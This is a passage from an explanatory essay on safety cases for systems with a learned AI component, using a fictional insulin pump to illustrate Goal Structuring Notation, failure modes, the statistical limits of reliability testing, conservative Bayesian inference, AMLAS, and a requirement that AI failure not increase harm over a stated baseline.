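# Safety cases for systems that must stay safe when their AI component fails

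## What a safety case is and what counts as an AI failure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and medical devices write safety cases, and regulators and independent assessors check them for flaws. "Assurance case" is the broader term for this kind of argument about any critical property, such as security.

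Some of these systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. It might read a scan, spot a pedestrian or estimate how much insulin someone needs. A safety case can try to show that this component will not fail, or it can assume that the component will sometimes fail and show that people stay safe when it does. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK nuclear regulator, bases the safety argument mainly on the surrounding system, on the grounds that engineers are unlikely to achieve as much confidence in an AI component as they can in conventional software or hardware.

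Safety cases grew out of accidents, though historians disagree about which one. The 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*), and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) traces the concept to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. Part of the disagreement is probably about what the term covers. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) places the demand for an explicit argument in the 1970s. After Cullen's report, offshore operators had to submit a case showing that they had identified the major accident hazards and that risks to people were as low as reasonably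 practicable. Older law had prescribed the means, but now the regulator set the goal and the operator had to show how it met that goal. High-rise housing also came to require safety cases after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

### An insulin pump with a learned dosing model

Consider an insulin pump for a person with diabetes (all numbers here are fictional). A sensor measures the wearer's glucose, and every five minutes a learned model proposes a dose. A fixed rule reduces any proposal above 0.3 units to 0.3. If a proposal does not arrive on time, or if the wearer switches the model off, the pump stops using the model and returns to a preset rate of 0.1 units every five minutes. In this wearer, one extra unit of insulin eventually lowers blood glucose by 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).

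The capping rule is a guard, a separate part that can override the learned component. The preset rate is the fallback, the simpler behaviour that takes over when the learned component is not working.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case for this pump would contain many small pieces of the following kind.

- Claim: a wrong proposal from the model cannot make the pump deliver a dangerous overdose.
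- Argument: every dose passes through the capping rule, and a dose at the cap is harmless.
- Evidence: in a bench test of 10,000 proposals, many of them absurd, no dose exceeded 0.3 units.
- Context: an adult wearer whose doctor has approved the cap.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the part engineers are most likely to think they can do without. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, a developer recalls being assigned in 2017 to build a safety assurance case for a submission to the US Food and Drug Administration. The team already had design documents, risk files and verification reports, and the developer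 could not see what a safety case would add.

The four lines above show what it adds, because they contain a mistake that makes the claim false even though every line of evidence is true. The bench test covered doses only one at a time. A model that proposes 0.3 units every five minutes for an hour delivers 3.6 units, while the preset rate would have delivered 1.2. If the wearer needed only the preset amount, the extra 2.4 units will eventually lower glucose by 4.8 mmol/L, for example from a healthy 7.0 to 2.2, which is low enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness.

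Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to catch this sort of gap systematically. They write that many steps in current safety cases are inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the higher one likely but don't guarantee it. They ask for deductive steps wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be. A deductive step usually needs an extra "side condition", which here would be "no sequence of capped doses is dangerous". Writing the condition down lets others ask for evidence that it holds. They call a reason to doubt a step a "defeater", and they compare looking for defeaters in an argument to looking for hazards in a machine.

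They apply a similar discipline to the evidence, which should discriminate between a claim and its opposite. With *e* for the evidence and *c* for the claim, one popular measure of its weight is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is positive for strong evidence, near zero for evidence that would look much the same either way, and negative for counter-evidence. The pump's bench log would look the same whether or not an hour of capped doses is dangerous, so on that question it weighs nothing. For the narrower claim that no single dose exceeds 0.3 units, the log is good evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby do not advise calculating the figure in most cases; a rough judgement of low, medium or high already forces the right question.

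Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the same reasoning in a diagram. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines its symbols. A claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle, the argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and evidence is a "solution" in a circle that holds only a reference to the report or log. An assumption goes in an oval marked with an A. Solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach the context.

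In GSN, evidence (a circle) can directly support only a goal (a rectangle), so the pump's argument has to split into two lower goals. The bench test is the evidence for the first, "Every dose passes through the capping rule." The second, "A dose at the cap is harmless," has no evidence, so it carries a small hollow diamond, which marks it as undeveloped. A reviewer can see this gap in the diagram without reading the test report.

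The GSN standard has its own example of a hypothetical insulin pump, without AI. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the strategy is to argue for this by addressing each credible hazard. The design documents might no longer describe the pump accurately if a patient has altered it. The example responds to this doubt with two claims, that there are no reports of patients tampering with the pump and that the pump's own consistency checks would very probably reveal tampering.

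SCSC state that using GSN to diagram an argument does not establish its truth. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that the practice can become a paperwork exercise. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that this had happened. Habli and colleagues also concede that robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a way of regulating is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. The most one can safely say is that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge.

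### Hazard, harm, severity and risk

Harm is injury to people or damage to their health. A hazard is a circumstance that can lead to harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with the likelihood that the harm occurs. For the pump, one hazard is that the wearer receives more insulin than they need. The harm is low blood glucose, and its severity ranges from shakiness to death.

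That description does not include AI. A jammed button or a misread prescription could produce the same hazard as a wrong proposal from the model. Adelard therefore recommend analysing the whole system before the AI component. This order also matters because a component that controls nothing can still contribute to a hazard. In their example, an AI tool only summarises a plant's logs and cannot shut anything down, but an operator acts on the summary.

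### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, and the standard reference for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering the service it should deliver. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. For example, a bug in the pump's ordinary software is a fault, and it may have no effect for years. When the faulty line runs and stores a wrong dose, the stored value is an error. If the pump then delivers that dose, it has failed. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the system that contains it.

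A simple model gives the system four possible states: working, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault moves it from working to error, from which it may recover or fail. In a safe failure, the system does less than it should but hurts nobody, as when a train stops between stations. An unsafe failure exposes someone to harm.

Three strategies follow, each acting at a different point in the picture:

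- Avoiding faults means keeping the system out of the error state altogether, through careful design, review and the removal of mistakes before release.
- Tolerating faults means accepting that errors will occur and getting the system back to working before the service suffers, for example by letting two good sensors outvote a broken one.
- Managing failure means accepting that the service will be lost and steering the system into safe failure.

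The pump's capping rule is an attempt at tolerance. If the model proposes 5 units, the rule cuts the dose to 0.3 and the pump keeps running. Returning to the preset rate is failure management, because the wearer loses the fine adjustment but keeps a basic supply of insulin. Whether that counts as safe depends on the baseline, which is the situation the harm is compared with.

A learned component undermines the strategy of avoiding faults more than any other. If a trained network proposes a wrong dose, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Adelard calls the notion of a fault in an AI component "contestable", because the component's behaviour comes from data and not from a design that engineers can trace. A complete specification would settle what counts as wrong, but engineers who had one could probably write the function as ordinary software, without AI. Mistakes are also hard to repair,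 because retraining to correct one changes the component's behaviour on every input and is likely to introduce others.

It is more practical to judge the component by its output than by its internal workings. A component failure is any output of the learned component that departs from what the system needs, including output that is late, stale or missing. This definition is slightly wider than Adelard's term "error", which covers behaviour that does not meet the design intent, because the intent may itself be mistaken. For example, if developers forgot to account for exercise, a dosing model that does exactly what they asked still proposes too much insulin for someone out running.

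### How a learned component fails

The kinds of failure differ most in how easily anyone can notice them.

| Failure | In the insulin pump | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The model crashes and sends nothing | A timer, within five minutes |
| Late output | The proposal due at 12:00 arrives at 12:04 | A timer, if the pump enforces the deadline |
| Stale output | The sensor freezes, and the model keeps proposing doses for an old glucose reading | A time stamp on the reading, if the pump checks it |
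| Confident wrong output | The model proposes 0.3 units when the wearer needs none | Nothing in the proposal itself |
| Gradual drift | The wearer's body changes over months, and proposals creep too high | Comparison with results over weeks |
| Correct output, misused | The pump gives the right dose, and the wearer also injects the amount on the screen | Nothing in the pump, which has no record of the injection |

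Missing, late and stale outputs are old problems in ordinary electronics, and engineers know how to build timers to detect them. The other three kinds of failure need more explanation.

Drift can happen without any change to the component. Adelard trace it to causes ranging from a new way of running a plant to an ageing sensor. A trained model tends to do best on inputs that were common in its training data, so its performance can drop when the mix of inputs shifts, even if each input looks ordinary. The component itself can also change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a large language model that another company maintains and may update without notice, so the system's owner cannot count on freezing the version that the safety case described.

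Misuse of correct output is not strictly a failure of the component, but it belongs in the table because the harm is the same. People may credit the component with more understanding than it has, or use it for a purpose nobody has assessed it for. They may also distrust it when it is right. Adelard observe that AI systems sometimes reach a goal by an unexpected route, and that the first steps can look identical to a malfunction. If the dosing model rightly cuts insulin ahead of a fall in glucose, a worried wearer may override it and cause the harm that the cut would have prevented.

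Confident wrong output is the hardest of the six failures to deal with, because it often raises no alarm. Adelard call problems such as drift and hallucination (plausible but false output from a generative model) "pathologies", which may or may not produce "symptoms" that an operator or monitor can observe. They judge that developers cannot in general eradicate hallucination from language models, so the wider system has to detect and correct it. A confidence score is of limited help because it usually comes from the same component as the answer, and Adelard warn against reading it as a probability.

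The hour of capped overdoses was a failure of this kind. Each proposal arrived on time, used a fresh reading and stayed within the cap, so the pump had no reason to withdraw the model. Insulin works slowly, so by the time the sensor showed glucose falling, the pump would already have delivered much of the excess. The pump could go from working to error to unsafe failure while its timer and capping rule both operated as designed.

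## Why testing alone cannot show that the AI will not fail

The pump may be unable to detect a wrong dose that the dosing model proposes with high confidence, so the pump's makers might test the model to try to show in advance that it will almost never make such an error. The rarer these errors must be, the more testing this takes, and if they must be extremely rare, no feasible amount is enough.

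### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the model has a fixed probability *p* of proposing a dangerous dose on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, engineers can therefore put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate with 95% confidence. A bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure, and one in a million requires about 3 million.

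One pump makes 288 proposals a day, so 30,000 proposals take 104 days and 3 million take more than 28 years. One in a million is not a strict target for a device that doses this often, because ten thousand wearers would receive about a billion proposals a year, of which about a thousand would be dangerous. If one failure occurs during testing, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the one-in-a-million claim then takes 4.7 million tests.

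Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the "95%" describes the test, meaning that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, but that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

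Aviation has much stricter targets. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that a modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so it can have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

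*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a rule for predicting reliability from testing alone. If all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, it has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Even a billion hours of failure-free testing would therefore give only an even chance of another billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

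In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail once. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Using data from an earlier experiment with six programs, they estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be removed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.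 In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

These figures are for systems that act many times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would fall to 32 years for a system that handles one input an hour, and to 16 months for one input a day. They treated such slow systems as outside their subject, but much medical AI is this slow. At a tenth of a second per test, the pump's 3 million tests would take three and a half days on a simulator.

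For moderate targets, the number of tests need not be the obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Their doubts were now about the test equipment and whatever decides if each result is correct. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, as many readers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

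### What the tests have to be like

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests resemble a random sample of real use. The pump's bench test included many absurd proposals, which made it a reasonable way to look for bugs in the capping rule, but it could not have given a failure rate for the model. Data from real use can also mislead, because the 288 proposals from one wearer's quiet day are so alike that they count for much less than 288 separate tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates what happens when an assessor allows for this clustering. As clean results accumulated, the confidence the assessor could guarantee rose at first and then fell towards zero, because a very long clean run might come from a long stretch of easy conditions as well as from reliable software.

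The tests also need a correct way to judge each result, which engineers call an oracle. Judging a dose is hard because nobody sees what a different dose would have done. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty in cars. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it. The rarer the failure, the more accurate the oracle has to be. An oracle that wrongly fails one good dose in 10,000 would produce 300 false failures in 3 million tests, and somebody would have to investigate each of them. If the oracle ignores the same effects of exercise that the developers overlooked, it would pass the doses that endanger a runner.

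Finally, test results predict later performance only if the model and the conditions it runs in stay similar. A new group of patients, a new glucose sensor or an update to the model can break this assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues more strictly that test results support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that the engineers tested. By that standard, a team that retrains its model every month would have to restart testing each time and could never complete 28 years of proposals.

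### How prior confidence reduces the number of tests

Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and the safety record suggests that they are right to. They can do so because engineers examine the design and the code until they are confident that few or no faults remain, which leaves much less for testing to establish. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers missed hazards or wrote the wrong requirements. The methods for checking the software are fairly elementary, mainly code review, automated analysis of the code and testing.

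Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such prior confidence with test results. It normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in such detail, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those details. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. Engineers state only what they can defend, for example "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no worse than our design target", and then calculate with the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

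Call the prior confidence *θ*, the design target *ε* and the bound that the engineers want to claim *p*. If there have been no failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole of *θ* exactly at the target, and all the remaining doubt at a failure rate only just worse than *p*, where tests have the most trouble exposing it. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the claim is true after *n* clean tests:

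*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose the pump's makers want to claim a failure rate of at most one in a million, and their design target is one in 100 million.

| Prior confidence that the model meets the target | Clean tests for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | None |

With a prior of about 50%, the engineers need roughly as many tests as under the 3/*n* rule. With a prior of 95%, they need no tests, because they have already assumed what the tests were meant to show.

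American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe. Zhao and colleagues recalculated that distance to include prior confidence that the car meets a design target of being a hundred times safer than those drivers. The car would need 69 million miles if that confidence were 90%, and 476 million if it were 10%. With this prior, no number of miles without a death can support a claim that the car is safer than the design target.

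The reduction in test miles also depends on a record without deaths. For a claim of being 20% safer than human drivers, with 43 deaths during testing, Zhao and colleagues found that the conservative method needed 79 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation. New versions also need more testing. If engineers are 99% sure that a new version is no worse than one that has already driven 69 million miles without a death, they need another 19 million miles to make the same claim for it. If they are only 80% sure, they need another 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch.

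An assessor who means to be cautious can still be far too optimistic if the log does not separate types of failure. Salako and Muhammad compared logs that record only that a failure occurred with logs that separate false alarms from missed dangers. The distinction made no difference until there was a failure. After a single failure, an assessor who took account of the two types could need about a thousand times as many further clean results to regain the lost confidence as one who did not, and under a weaker prior assumption no number would be enough. A log for the pump should therefore at least separate too much insulin from too little.

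Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for well-understood software. If we are 95% confident beforehand that it has no faults, then after *n* hours without a failure we can expect about 10*n* more. They combine this with a gradual release. If a small fleet will run for 100,000 hours in total in the first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing may be enough to begin, and a first year without failures then supports operation in the second. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to releases that rely only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts a gradual release where the prior confidence is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users still face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day.

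Prior confidence in a neural network is hard to justify. Reviewers of ordinary software can gain confidence by reading the code, but they cannot read a network's numerical weights in a comparable way. A good track record with earlier products adds only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if *n* out of *n* earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the eleventh product still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

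*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes obtaining the prior from robustness verification, a mathematical check that small changes to an input do not change the output. The idea is sensible but limited. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report that such methods do not scale to the networks in many industrial products, and that robustness to tiny mathematical changes may not correspond to robustness to changes that matter in the world, such as fog.

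Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% in their example could come from simple safety channels instead of the network. These channels use no machine learning, and engineers can verify them in the usual way. The reduction of 206 million miles would then come mostly from the safeguards around the AI.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), by two researchers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, makes a general case for relying on such safeguards. It argues that if black-box tests cannot provide enough confidence, developers who want "safe AI" must restrict themselves to types of AI that they can analyse, control how the model learns, or discard any output that breaks a rule. Each of these gives up some of the performance that made AI attractive. The paper proposes using AI to improve the system and leaving safety to something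 simpler. In a car, AI could run the adaptive cruise control while radar and a few fixed rules prevent collisions. If the AI misbehaves, the car brakes unnecessarily, which is a nuisance and a reliability problem but much easier to justify than a crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the same position more bluntly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They want engineers to stop trying to make AI safe by aligning models, and to treat the models as untrusted black boxes inside systems with outside checks. They are particularly doubtful about language models, because secondary training cannot remove a huge number of individually rare defects, which is the same problem as the 5,000-year bugs.

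Both pairs of authors allow exceptions. Winther and Fredriksen say that if the AI is a key safety element, the safety case needs evidence about the AI itself, and that in autonomous driving AI is sometimes the only realistic option. Their substitute for AI in lane-keeping is a cable under the road surface, which hardly any road has. They also leave out how people interact with AI, which is a large part of the risk in medicine. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two positions, based on how much credit a safety case takes for the good behaviour of the learned component.

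### AMLAS, a safety case for the component itself

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is for safety cases that rely on the AI component working correctly. Paterson and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a detector that finds stop signs in a car's video.

1. Scoping. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the detector must achieve, whatever technology is inside it. This stage delivers the component's safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames once it is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
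2. Machine learning requirements. The engineers turn these into targets that they can measure on a model. One is a score of at least 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines finding, naming and locating objects. Another is that the score must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The stage delivers the targets, along with expert review or simulation results showing that they are the right ones.
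3. Data. The stage delivers three sets of data, for development, internal testing and final verification, and a justification that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also add synthetic images because there are too few with heavy rain.
4. Learning. Developers train many candidate models and choose one with an acceptable trade-off between missed and false signs. They deliver the model, its internal test results and a log that gives the reason for each design decision.
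5. Verification. The team tests the model on data that its developers have not used, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where possible, they add mathematical proofs of robustness. The stage delivers the results and a justification that the tests were demanding enough.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model on the car's own hardware and repeat the tests, because a lighter software library may store the weights less precisely. They deliver the new results, a log of assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and arrangements for monitoring whether those assumptions still hold.

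Each stage also produces part of an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and these parts together form the component's safety case. The method is for models that learn from labelled examples, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn by trial and reward.

AMLAS does not remove the statistical limits of testing. Whatever hides a sign in one frame, such as fog, will probably still hide it several frames later, so a detector's misses are not independent. If they were, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss a sign in ten frames in a row only about once in 10 trillion signs. The real rate is probably much higher. An average score can also conceal the difference between a detector that misses an occasional frame of every sign and one that never sees a few particular signs, which could make a car drive through the same junctions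 without stopping every time.

AMLAS does trace each hazard to the requirement, data and test that address it. Paterson and colleagues describe its use on a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Clinical deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had missed, in which the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. This prompted a review of the hazard analysis. Another team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Deciding what counts as unsafe treatment was a significant challenge that required clinicians, developers and safety engineers to work together. These cases suggest that the method is workable, but they do not measure whether it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it, and say it remains an open question how to define precise safety metrics and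 justify the choice of data. They also say that AMLAS has to be combined with methods that cover the whole system.

### Where each approach needs the other

Winther and Fredriksen's approach works best when a separate safety function already exists. Without one, they say, engineers must show that a monitor can detect trouble and hand over control in time, that the older controller can then keep the system safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable that controller. Insulin works too slowly for the insulin pump to meet the timing condition, so its makers need either a better guard or good evidence about the model. The same is true of any system without an outside check, such as a self-driving car that can perceive the road only through AI.

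Evidence about the model is also useful when there is a guard. Suppose the model makes dangerous proposals at a rate *m*, and the guard lets through a fraction *g* of them. The wearer then receives dangerous doses at a rate of *m* × *g*. To claim a rate of one in a million, the makers could show that *m* is at most one in 10,000, by running 30,000 tests in which the model proposes nothing dangerous, and that *g* is at most one in 100, by giving the guard 300 dangerous proposals and having it stop them all. That takes about 30,300 tests instead of 3 million, although the confidence that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%. If the makers could show only that *m* is at most one in 100, they would have to show that *g* is at most one in 10,000, which would take 30,000 dangerous proposals.

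This calculation is valid only if the guard is tested on the kinds of dangerous proposal that the model makes. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. The pump's capping rule could stop all 300 absurd doses in a test and still let through every dose in an hour of capped overdoses. For that failure, *g* is 1 and the guard adds no protection.

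## The requirement that harm does not increase when the AI fails

The calculations above all depend on how often the model fails, which is the figure engineers find hardest to establish. Engineers don't need this figure if they instead claim that when the AI fails, people are no worse off than they would have been under some stated baseline, such as the care they had before. "No-increase requirement" is a working name for this claim, not a term from any standard.

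### An exact definition

Let *f* be one way in which the AI component can fail, such as working from a frozen sensor reading. The requirement is that, for every *f* in the safety case,

E[harm when the AI fails in mode *f*] ≤ E[harm at the baseline],

where E is the expected value and both sides cover the same cases, namely those in which *f* occurs. The left side is the harm from the whole system, including its guards and fallback. If harm ranges from shakiness to death, the makers also have to say how many of one count as much as the other.

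The words "the same cases" matter because AI failures are rarely a random sample of patients. Suppose ordinary care harms 10 in 10,000 patients on average, but 40 in 10,000 of those with kidney disease. An AI that fails only on kidney patients and harms 30 in 10,000 of them meets the requirement, because ordinary care would have harmed 40, even though 30 is above the overall average. An AI that fails only on straightforward patients and harms 5 in 10,000 of them violates the requirement if ordinary care harms only 1 in 10,000 of those patients.

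Assessing each failure mode separately keeps mild failures from masking a severe one in the average. Suppose nine failures in ten are crashes that bring a nurse to the bedside, with harm of 5 in 10,000, and the tenth is an overdose, with harm of 50 in 10,000. The average over all failures is 9.5, which is below the baseline of 10 for ordinary care, but the harm from overdoses is five times that baseline.

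This division can be too fine. If every patient counted as a separate failure mode, no system would pass, because some patients always do worse than they otherwise would have, if only through bad luck. The makers should therefore use the hazard analysis to set the list of modes before they see any results.

### Designs A and B

A limit on average harm is a different requirement, and a design can meet one without meeting the other. In this fictional example, the AI fails in 1% of cases, and the baseline harm is the same in those cases as in all others.

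| Harm per 10,000 patients | Baseline | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI works (99% of cases) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| When the AI fails (1% of cases) | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 6.98 | 8.02 |

A's average is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 500 = 6.98, and B's is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 10 = 8.02. A is better on average, but only B meets the no-increase requirement.

The argument for A is that it leads to less harm. Among a million patients, 1,000 are harmed at the baseline, 698 with A and 802 with B, so 104 more people are harmed with B than with A. Patients who cannot tell in advance whether the AI will fail on them have a lower risk with A. Societies accept this kind of trade elsewhere. Airbags have killed people who would otherwise have survived, but cars have them because they save many more. Adelard also allow for it. They list three claims that could justify an AI component: that the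 system tolerates the component's failures, that other parts stop those failures from causing harm, or that the remaining risk is acceptable because the AI prevents greater risks. Design A relies on the third claim.

The first reason to prefer B is that the 1% failure rate may be wrong. If the AI fails in a fraction *q* of cases, A's average harm is 2 + 498*q* and B's is 8 + 2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1.21%, and above 1.61% A is worse than having no AI at all. A new sensor or a different mix of patients could raise the number of failures in 10,000 cases from 100 to 121, and that increase could easily go unnoticed. B's average harm never exceeds 10, even if the AI fails every time.

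In any design, if *W* is the harm when the AI works, *F* the harm when it fails, and *q* the failure rate, the average harm is (1 − *q*)*W* + *qF*. This average stays at or below the baseline for every *q* if and only if *W* and *F* are both at or below the baseline. Requiring that failure does not increase harm, and that the working AI is no worse than the baseline, is therefore equivalent to requiring that average harm stay at or below the baseline whatever the failure rate.

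It also matters who is harmed. A's failures affect 10,000 people in a million and harm 500 of them, where ordinary care would have harmed 10. If the failures occur at random, everybody's risk still falls, but if they are concentrated among people with one rare condition, those people face a 5% risk of harm for everybody else's benefit and have no reason to agree to it. The best remedy may then be not to use the AI for that group.

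If the 1% failure rate is accurate and stable and the failures are random, A is the better design, and a regulator would find it hard to justify insisting on B. But A loses its advantage if the failure rate is about a fifth higher than expected, which is a small estimation error for a learned component.

The makers could also add a guard to A that detects failures and returns the patient to ordinary care. If it caught every failure, the average harm would be 8.02, the same as B's, even if it also withdrew the AI needlessly in three-quarters of the cases where the AI was right. If it missed 2% of failures, the average harm when the AI fails would be 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 19.8, almost twice the baseline. Under a strict reading of the requirement, this guard must catch every failure unless the fallback is better than ordinary care. Makers will usually need to state in advance a small allowed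 increase in harm, which also affects how large a trial they need. With a limit of 12 instead of 10, the guard could miss about one failure in 245.

### Which baseline to use

The requirement means little until the makers name the baseline they are comparing against. For example, in one failure mode of the insulin pump, wearers have 25 episodes of severe low glucose per 1,000 people a year (again, the numbers are fictional).

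| Baseline | Severe lows per 1,000 people a year | Does 25 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Care before the AI: injections and regular finger-prick tests | 20 | No |
| The present pump with the model switched off | 30 | Yes |
| A fixed tolerable risk | 5 | No |

The pump with its model switched off does worse than the old injections because its wearers have stopped doing finger-prick tests. A maker who chose this baseline would be counting a loss of protection that the pump itself had caused in the pump's favour.

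The comparison that matters most to patients is with care before the AI was introduced. This comparison requires a record of that care that includes more than a single number. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which covers devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment automatically, recommends that manufacturers identify current care under accepted guidelines and how the device departs from it. For example, a clinician may assess the whole patient before changing a treatment, while the device adjusts it from one measurement.

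The easiest baseline to test against is the present system with the AI switched off, because engineers can run it. Winther and Fredriksen describe an upgrade in which an AI takes over from an existing controller while a separate safety function stays in place. A monitor tracks the state of the system and can return control to the old controller at any time. They argue that safety will be "as before", provided that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

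That argument also depends on how often the safety function has to act. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller triggers it once a year, it will fail to act when needed about once in 1,000 years. If a misbehaving AI triggers it 50 times a year, that becomes once in 20 years, even though the safety function has not changed. In Winther and Fredriksen's design, the monitor is meant to improve reliability by limiting how often the AI triggers the safety function, but it also affects safety.

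A fixed tolerable risk does not depend on how good earlier care was, and it is the only option when the AI does something that nobody did before. But engineers must show an absolute level of harm instead of comparing two systems, and if that level is very low, the testing problem returns.

No single baseline is best for every purpose. A sensible safety case for the pump would use care before the AI as the baseline for its main claim. It would use the switched-off pump as the baseline for routine tests, after checking that the switched-off pump is no worse than the earlier care.

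### Existing rules that contain part of the idea

Each of the following rules covers only part of the requirement. Some make manufacturers assume that a component has failed, and others make them compare a new system with an old one.

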